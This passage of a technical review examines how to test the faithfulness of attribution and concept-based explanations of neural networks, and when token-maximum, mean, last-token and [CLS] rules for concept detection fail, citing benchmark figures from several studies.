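ROAD (remove and debias), which Yao Rong and colleagues published in 2022, avoids retraining. Rong and colleagues were concerned that the shape of the removed region alone can reveal the class, as when a dog-shaped gap suggests a dog. ROAD therefore fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the gap harder to notice. The method suits images better than text because averaging two neighbouring words does not produce a word.

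F-Fidelity, from Xu Zheng and colleagues in 2024, fine-tunes the model on randomly masked inputs, without using any attribution map. The test then removes only a random part of the highly ranked tokens, so that the number missing stays within the range used in fine-tuning. This takes much less compute than retraining the model for every map. However, the model tested is still slightly altered, and for a concept map, which explains how well embeddings align with a concept vector, fine-tuning could move the embeddings away from that vector.

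### Randomising the model

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check that requires no deletion. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the attribution maps before and after. A map that hardly changes can't explain what the network learned. Guided backpropagation, a popular method at the time, produced nearly the same sharp outlines with random weights, while the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed.

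Passing the check is weak evidence that an attribution is faithful, because a map of meaningless noise would also pass if it depended on the weights. The check is most useful for ruling methods out.

If the map shows alignment with a concept vector, a researcher must also choose whether to keep the old vector or fit a new one to the randomised model. Keeping the old vector gives the clearer test because it no longer has any special connection with the concept, such as "dog". A map that still outlined the dog would therefore reflect edges or colours in the image. Another check would keep the model unchanged and replace the concept vector with a random direction. If the "dog" vector and a random direction produced similar maps, the maps would reflect the image more than the concept.

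### Rebuilding the output from concepts

A concept explanation can be tested more directly than an ordinary heatmap. It assigns weights to the concepts behind a classifier's answer, so if it is faithful, combining those concepts with those weights should reproduce the answer. Kumar and Ahuja base their measure, SURF (surrogate faithfulness), on this idea in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025). They reject deleting concepts as a test because nobody knows how to remove one without affecting others, and because the altered embeddings may be as unnatural as masked images.

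SURF applies to a classifier's final layer. This layer takes a single embedding h and computes a raw score, or logit, for each class i:

yᵢ = ⟨h, fᵢ⟩ + bᵢ

where fᵢ is the class's weight vector and bᵢ a constant. The explanation provides K concepts for the class, each with an importance αᵢₖ. If pᵢₖ is the amount of concept k in the embedding, the rebuilt logit is

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ pᵢₖ + bᵢ

This formula needs no training. SURF compares the rebuilt outputs with the real ones for every class, not just the predicted one, and reports two errors. The first is the average absolute error of the logits. The second is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities computed from the logits, and it ranges from 0 to 1. If the real probabilities for three classes are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the rebuilt ones are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the second error is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2.

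Kumar and Ahuja compared SURF with two older measures, using a ResNet-50 that classifies 101 kinds of object. They began with a perfect explanation, in which each class's only concept is its own weight vector. They then randomised the importances, and finally the concepts too. The table gives the error in the probabilities.

| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random importances and concepts |
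|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE's measure | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's measure | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

Only SURF's score gets worse at each step. ICE's measure rebuilds the embedding from the concepts and passes it through the original layer. It doesn't use the importances, so it can't detect that they are wrong. ConceptSHAP's measure trains a network with about a million parameters to rebuild the embedding, and it gives the random explanation a far better score than the perfect one.

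This is good evidence that a faithfulness measure should use every part of the explanation, but weaker evidence that SURF is accurate in general. The perfect explanation has exactly the form that SURF assumes, so an error of zero was guaranteed. ConceptSHAP's network could in principle have rebuilt the outputs almost exactly from the perfect concepts, yet it matched the model's top class only 9% of the time, which suggests that its training went badly. SURF's error is also sensitive to scale. With random importances it rises to 0.862, although the rebuilt outputs still have the correct top class in 97.5% of cases. The random importances lie between 0 and 1 and probably shrink the logits, which flattens the probabilities across the 101 classes.

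The researchers then applied SURF to seven methods that discover concepts without labels, allowing each five concepts per class. The table gives the error in the probabilities and how often the rebuilt output's top class matches the model's. The VGG11 results, for an older image network, come from the appendix by Kumar and Ahuja.

| Method | ResNet-50, error | ResNet-50, same top class | VGG11, error | VGG11, same top class |
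|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.567 | 62.4% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% | not tested | not tested |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% | 0.738 | 83.3% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.616 | 93.7% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.844 | 51.0% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% | 0.884 | 1.1% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% | 0.936 | 0.4% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. In a separate test on a model that estimates people's ages from photographs, the sparse autoencoder's explanation differed from the model's estimate by an average of 3.67 years. This discrepancy is large, given that the model's estimates missed the true ages by 5.14 years.

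The evaluation of the classifiers is stricter than some uses of an explanation require. Most of the methods find a class's concepts only from images of that class, so they are unlikely to reconstruct its score on other images. Someone who wants to know why the model chose "kangaroo" may care less about its exact probability for "piano". On VGG11, the best method depends on the criterion, since the sparse autoencoder has the smallest error but ICE matches the top class much more often.

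SURF and deletion also give different results when comparing MCD with HU-MCD, a revision that finds concepts in segmented parts of images. HU-MCD's developers used a deletion test to argue that it was more faithful than MCD, but under SURF it is ahead only when both methods use few concepts.

We can infer little from either result about maps of token scores. SURF needs a linear path from the concepts to the output, but many useful concept vectors come from a transformer's middle layers, which are followed by more nonlinear layers. A vector for "joy" also isn't meant to account for the whole output, so failing to rebuild the output from it wouldn't be evidence against the vector.

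Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, used a language model instead of a formula to evaluate concept explanations. They showed it examples of a text classifier's predictions together with the explanations, then asked it to predict the classifier's output on new texts without explanations. They found that singular value decomposition, a standard way of extracting directions from data, did well on several existing measures but produced less useful concepts than non-negative matrix factorisation, which was the best method overall. This kind of test can expose explanations that are accurate but unreadable, but it can't isolate faithfulness, because a low score may also come from badly named concepts or a language model that is poor at using the explanations.

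### Models that write their answers

The supplement to *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (2025) argues that deletion tests are invalid for language models that describe images. A classifier has a fixed list of classes, so it gives a confidence for "dog" however much of the image is masked. A multimodal language model writes its answer word by word, so masking part of the image may lead it to write a sentence without "dog", leaving no confidence to compare. The supplement also objects to the amount of computation, since every generated token needs its own series of masked images. The paper instead evaluates its maps by how well they match labelled objects, which measures plausibility.

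The first objection applies only if the model is free to rewrite its answer. A researcher can hold the original text fixed and ask how probable the model finds "dog" at that position when part of the image is hidden. Petsiuk and colleagues had already done this for image captions in 2018, by calculating

P(wₖ | image, w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

for the masked image and the unchanged earlier words. The probability exists even if the model would now prefer to write something else.

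Holding the text fixed also has drawbacks. After "a man throws a frisbee to his", the word "dog" is likely whatever the picture contains, so masking the dog may have little effect. That result would be correct for "dog", but it wouldn't show what led the model to mention a frisbee. A caption written for the full picture also fits a masked one poorly, which makes the input even less like the training data. The test still takes a lot of computation, because each word has its own map and therefore its own order of deletion.

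Goldberg and colleagues can still use deletion on Llama, because the similarity between embeddings and a target can be computed for any masked input, whether or not the model generates text.

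## When does each approach fail?

Tail detection fails when a concept doesn't make any single token stand out, or when a token stands out for some other reason. Global aggregation fails when its summary of the input contains too little of the concept or too much of what usually surrounds it. Experiments have demonstrated some of these failures, while others follow from how the methods work but nobody has tested them properly yet.

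### Concepts spread over a passage

Tail detection fails most clearly on sarcasm, which often depends on a whole sentence rather than one word. Goldberg and colleagues adapted iSarcasm, a dataset of sarcastic tweets with sincere versions written by the same people. They used GPT-4o to surround each sarcastic tweet with literal sentences and expand each sincere version into a literal post, producing 1,734 posts. They then tried four kinds of concept vector on two models.

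| Model and concept vector | Highest token (F1) | Best other aggregation rule (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, average | 0.817 | 0.860 ([CLS]-style) |
| Llama, linear separator | 0.918 | 0.905 (last token) |
| Llama, k-means | 0.754 | 0.820 (last token) |
| Llama, cluster separator | 0.867 | 0.870 (last token) |
| Qwen, average | 0.792 | 0.889 ([CLS]-style) |
| Qwen, linear separator | 0.885 | 0.917 ([CLS]-style) |
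| Qwen, k-means | 0.729 | 0.845 (mean) |
| Qwen, cluster separator | 0.796 | 0.886 ([CLS]-style) |

On the six main datasets that Goldberg and colleagues used, the highest token activation leads in 47 of the 48 combinations of dataset, model and kind of concept vector. On the sarcasm data, it leads in only one of eight. In four of the seven losses, the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The three clear losses are all on Qwen, by 0.09 to 0.12. Half of the posts are sarcastic, so a detector that always answers "sarcastic" would get an F1 of 0.67.

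One explanation is that sarcasm raises many tokens' scores moderately. The first version of the study seemed to support this, because F1 on iSarcasm peaked when the threshold admitted about 40% of in-concept tokens, compared with 2–10% for datasets such as COCO. But in the current version, a threshold that admits 10% gives an F1 of 0.918 with Llama's linear separator, the same as a fully tuned threshold. If both results are right, F1 must be nearly flat between 10% and 40%, so the peak at 40% is weak evidence of how many tokens the detector needs.

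Goldberg and colleagues suspect artefacts in the synthetic data instead. GPT-4o wrote the entire text of the sincere posts, while each sarcastic post contains a tweet that a person wrote. A summary of the whole text could pick up this difference in style without representing sarcasm. The strong last-token results fit this suspicion, because only about a quarter of the sarcastic posts should end with the sarcastic tweet. They don't prove it, since the last token can attend back to the tweet. A fairer test would put the human-written sincere versions into the same kind of neutral context. If the global rules still did better, sarcasm would be a real exception.

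Counterclaims in essays may be a milder case. The highest token loses only one of the 48 main comparisons, on PERSUADE, a collection of essays by American school students in which annotators marked counterclaims and rebuttals. With Qwen and cluster separators, the highest token scores 0.479 and asking the model directly scores 0.493, a difference well within the uncertainty.

The top-k mean or the maximum of rolling means should do better than the single highest score when a concept is spread across tokens.

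### One tail fraction for every concept

Choosing a separate threshold for each concept takes effort, so Goldberg and colleagues also tried a shortcut that always admits the top 10% of in-concept scores. With Llama's linear separators, the shortcut beats the strongest baseline on seven of eight datasets. On the eighth, PERSUADE, it scores 0.516, compared with 0.551 for the [CLS]-style baseline and 0.639 for the tuned threshold. The shortcut's interval overlaps the baseline's, so it isn't clearly worse, but it loses the whole advantage of tail detection there.

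Without tuning for each concept, the detector also scores 0.071 lower on the El Capitan reviews and 0.046 lower on Pascal. On the other five datasets it stays within 0.024 of the tuned detector, and on GoEmotions it does slightly better. The researchers conclude that tuning for each concept isn't necessary, which is reasonable for most of these datasets but not for PERSUADE.

A fixed fraction sets how many in-concept tokens pass the threshold, but not how many background tokens do. That number depends on how much the two distributions overlap. Longer inputs also cause more false alarms at a given threshold. The PERSUADE essays run to nearly 800 words, so length could explain much of the drop there, though this is an inference.

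The shortcut needs labels for individual tokens, which usually cost much more to collect than the whole-input labels that tuning requires.

### Sparse autoencoder concepts

The highest token loses its advantage when the concept comes from a sparse autoencoder. Goldberg and colleagues used existing autoencoders for CLIP on images and for Gemma, a Google language model, on text.

| Dataset | Highest token (F1) | Mean (F1) |
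|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.578 | 0.579 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.479 | 0.485 |
| Pascal | 0.668 | 0.670 |
| PERSUADE | 0.428 | 0.417 |
| El Capitan | 0.631 | 0.631 |
| GoEmotions | 0.389 | 0.386 |

All the differences are within the uncertainty. F1 also hardly changes with the tail fraction, so there is no sign that the reliable evidence is confined to the top few percent.

On COCO with CLIP, the maximum loses its advantage over the mean when autoencoder concepts replace linear separators. The maximum's F1 falls from 0.791 to 0.578, about twice as much as the mean's, which falls from 0.681 to 0.579. This result counts against the claim about tails more than against the maximum as a rule, since no other rule does much better.

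Goldberg and colleagues suggest that this is due to the autoencoder's training, which penalises activity. The penalty suppresses weak responses and shrinks strong ones, which may reduce the contrast between moderate and extreme scores. The two rules might also give similar results for a simpler reason. If a concept's activation is exactly zero on most tokens, its mean and maximum are above zero on the same inputs, so a detector that depends mainly on whether the concept was active anywhere will give nearly the same answers with either.

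Part of the overall drop may have causes other than sparsity. Each autoencoder was available at only one depth, 92% of the way through CLIP and 81% through Gemma, whereas the researchers could choose the best layer for the other vectors. The autoencoder's concepts are also unlabeled. Still, the same model can produce a useful tail with one kind of vector and not with another, so the tail must depend partly on the kind of vector. A researcher who has labels should probably use them to fit a linear separator. One who depends on an autoencoder has little reason to prefer either rule for detection.

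### Extreme tokens that don't describe their own location

Some tokens in transformers have extreme values for reasons unrelated to any particular concept. In 2023, Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues described attention sinks in language models, where the first few tokens attract a great deal of attention whatever they contain. In 2024, Mingjie Sun and colleagues showed that a few tokens, often including the first, have values thousands of times larger than usual in certain coordinates. They called these values massive activations.

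Image models have a similar problem. Timothée Darcet and colleagues reported in 2023 that about 2% of patches in DINOv2 had embeddings with norms roughly ten times larger than the rest. These patches tended to lie in plain areas such as sky, and they held little information about their own part of the image but a lot about the image as a whole. When the researchers gave the model a few blank extra tokens, called registers, it used those for global information and the outlier embeddings disappeared.

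The dot product of an embedding with a concept vector grows with the embedding's length, so taking the maximum can select an unusually long embedding that is barely aligned with the concept. For example, if the concept vector has length 1, an ordinary patch of length 1 and cosine similarity 0.6 scores 0.6, while an outlier of length 10 and cosine similarity 0.1 scores 1.0.

Whether normalisation fixes this depends on the method. Rescaling every embedding to length 1 lowers the outlier's score to 0.1, which solves the problem in this example. Dividing all embeddings by the same number doesn't help, because the outlier still scores highest. Standardising each coordinate helps partially. If one token in 256 has a huge value in some coordinate and the others are near zero, its standardised value is about √255, or 16 standard deviations, however large the original value was. That token can still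 dominate unless the concept vector gives that coordinate little weight.

Goldberg and colleagues normalise and centre each layer's embeddings with training-set statistics, which should limit the damage from outlying tokens. Their plots of where SuperActivators occur are also mildly reassuring for text. If attention sinks on first tokens caused most of the high scores, the scores would cluster at the very start even after adjusting for length, and they largely don't. The plots are less informative about images, because outlying patches can appear in any plain area.

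Normalisation can't help when the outlier token points towards the concept. A patch of sky that stores information about the whole image might score high for "dog" because there is a dog elsewhere in the image. The dog would be correctly detected, but the heatmap would highlight the sky. Fel and colleagues found similar behaviour in their "Elsewhere" directions.

A model with registers avoids some of this, but a maximum over image patches leaves the registers out. Fel and colleagues studied a version of DINOv2 with four registers and found directions specific to these tokens that represented properties of the whole scene, such as illumination or motion blur. Leaving out the registers is right for "dog", but it could mean missing "blurred photograph" altogether. For such concepts, reading the registers or a [CLS] token makes more sense than searching for the patch with the highest activation.

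Researchers using a model without registers can leave out the first token and any special tokens, compare embedding lengths, and check whether the same patches keep getting the highest scores for unrelated concepts. If so, those patches probably don't show where any of the concepts are.

### Thresholds on new data

Goldberg and colleagues list as a limitation that their detector, like others that use thresholds, needs validation data to set the threshold. They also excluded rare concepts from several datasets, where a concept needed at least 100 to 300 examples, depending on the dataset. Their results don't show how well tail detection works with a dozen examples.

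A threshold can lose accuracy even on new inputs from the same dataset. Hazenoot and colleagues shuffled 2,000 annotated sentences for each of their environmental, social and governance topics and split them into training, validation and test sets. They fitted thresholds for last-token concept scores on 500 validation sentences, then compared the results on 500 test sentences with the best that any threshold could have achieved there. The fitted thresholds fell short by an average of 0.013 in accuracy and 0.021 in F1, but the largest F1 shortfall was 0.252.

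The comparison slightly exaggerates the problem, because the best threshold in hindsight also benefits from luck. Another reason the F1 figures are erratic is that the researchers chose thresholds to maximise accuracy, and two thresholds with similar accuracy can have very different F1 scores. It is more sensible to tune for the measure that matters. These were last-token scores, so thresholds can be unstable even without taking the maximum over tokens.

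Changing the length or source of the text should do more harm, though these studies don't measure this effect for token maxima. Text from a new source can distort the maximum by introducing new kinds of false spikes, or distort the mean through a change of style that slightly raises every token's score.

Recalibrating either rule requires a sample of concept-free inputs from the new source, preferably of similar length. With 200 of them, a researcher can set the threshold so that it flags 10, for an estimated false-alarm rate of 5%. At a target of 1%, it would flag only two, too few for a reliable estimate. The researcher would also need some inputs that contain the concept to measure how many the new threshold misses.

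### Short evidence in a large input

Averaging token activations fails most clearly on CLEVR's images of single coloured shapes. With linear separators on CLIP, the mean activation has an F1 of 0.805 and the maximum has 0.994. With averaged concept vectors, the mean's F1 drops to 0.566 and the maximum's only to 0.989. If each colour and shape appears in a third of the images, a detector that marks every concept as present in every image would get 0.50, only slightly below the mean's 0.566.

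The shape occupies a small part of the image, so the mean is mostly background. But a [CLS] reading gets 0.994 and 0.983 on the same images, so the failure comes from averaging, not from global summaries in general. The failure also depends on the vector and the model, since the mean with linear separators on Llama reaches 0.965.

Long texts should make this dilution worse. In 2026, János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who were building detectors of cyber misuse for the Gemini models, reported that existing designs transferred badly from short inputs to long ones. A design based on maxima over tokens handled the change in length better. This supports using the maximum when harmful content may be a small part of a long conversation, although those detectors were more elaborate than a single concept vector with a threshold.

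One remedy is to average the scores within each paragraph and keep the highest average, a simpler version of the rolling-mean rule. This should work when the evidence fills a paragraph.

### Whatever comes last

The last token is an arbitrary place to look for a concept in an image, because in the usual patch order it is the bottom right corner. Using linear separators on COCO, Goldberg and colleagues found that the last token did about as well as a random patch on CLIP (0.516 against 0.514) and worse on Llama (0.361 against 0.412).

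In text, the last token can attend to everything before it, but it may not represent the concept. About three quarters of the augmented GoEmotions texts should end in neutral filler because of how the researchers arranged them. On these texts, with Llama's linear separators, the last token scores 0.210, compared with 0.187 for a random token and 0.449 for the token with the highest activation. But the last token did very well on the sarcasm data, where most of the sarcastic posts should also end in neutral text, so other factors must matter too. The model may carry sarcasm forward more easily than emotions, or the generated endings may differ between the sarcastic and non-sarcastic posts.

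Giving every input the same ending removes one source of variation. Hazenoot and colleagues placed each sentence in a fixed statement that directed the model towards the topic, and presented it in a chat format. A last-token probe then classified environmental sentences with an accuracy of 0.951, the best of their activation-based methods on that topic. Max pooling, applied to each coordinate separately, gave the best results for the other two topics. The wording of the statement affects the result, so choosing it requires validation data. The researchers chose it by hand from two to nine candidates for each model and topic.

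### Small objects and the [CLS] token

A [CLS] embedding has to summarise a whole image in one vector, so it might omit a cup on a crowded table. This is especially plausible for CLIP, because the captions it was trained on usually leave out minor objects.

The detection results are consistent with this but don't establish it. On CLEVR, the [CLS] token detects a small object about as well as the highest patch does. On COCO's busier photographs, it does worse, scoring 0.702 against the highest patch's 0.791 with linear separators on CLIP. Clutter could be the cause, but so could the training data, because each image supplies only one [CLS] embedding for fitting a concept vector, compared with hundreds of patches that also have location labels.

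For the unsupervised comparison, which used k-means, Goldberg and colleagues tested 83 concepts on Pascal but had only 50 groups of [CLS] embeddings, compared with 1,000 for patches, so at least 33 concepts had to share a [CLS] vector with another. On CLIP, the gap between the [CLS] token and the highest patch is 0.078 with linear separators and 0.134 with k-means. The shortage of [CLS] groups may explain some of that increase.

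Sorting the existing results by how much of the image each object covers would help show whether the [CLS] token omits small objects. If [CLS] detection fell much faster than patch detection as objects got smaller, that would confirm the omission. A reasonable but slower remedy would then be to crop the image into overlapping sections and read a [CLS] token from each.

### Vectors that include the surroundings

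People often appear near pans in photographs of kitchens, so a vector for "person" can partly represent kitchens. In an example from Goldberg and colleagues, the attribution map for the global "person" vector highlights jars and pans, while the map for the local target mostly highlights the person. In another example, the map for the global "TV" vector highlights books.

These examples show that the failure occurs, but they make it look more serious than the averages do. The kitchen example uses LIME with a linear separator on Llama, a combination for which the local target raises the average F1 on COCO only from 0.49 to 0.50, well within the error. The insertion and deletion scores are also better for the local target, but they compare maps that explain different quantities.

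A local target doesn't fix the underlying problem, because the global vector's scores determine which SuperActivators go into it. If a pan scores above the threshold for "person", its embedding becomes part of the target. Better negative examples should help more directly, because kitchens without people and people outside kitchens make it harder for a linear separator to use one to detect the other. The same images are also useful for testing. If a vector gives empty kitchens high scores for "person", it has learned the wrong thing, whatever rule is applied to those scores.

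### Failure conditions

In the table, "measured" means that an experiment showed the failure, even if its cause is uncertain. "Inferred" means that the failure follows from how the rule works or from related findings.

| Approach | Condition | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | Concept spread over a passage | Measured on sarcasm, possibly an artefact | Average the top few tokens or a short window |
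| Highest scores | Same tail fraction for every concept | Measured on PERSUADE | Tune each threshold on whole inputs |
| Highest scores | Sparse autoencoder concepts | Measured: no advantage over the mean | Use a linear separator if labels exist |
| Highest scores | Outlying tokens unrelated to local content | Outliers measured, effect on detection inferred | Rescale each embedding, leave out special tokens |
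| Both | New length or source | Inferred for token maxima and means | Recalibrate on similar inputs |
| Mean | Concept in a small part of the input | Measured on CLEVR | Average within passages and keep the highest |
| Last token | Uninformative ending | Measured on images, mixed results on text | Give every input the same ending |
| [CLS] token | Small object in a busy scene | Inferred | Read several crops |
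| Global vector | Concept usually appears with certain objects | Shown in examples, small average effect with LIME on COCO | Add negatives with the same surroundings |
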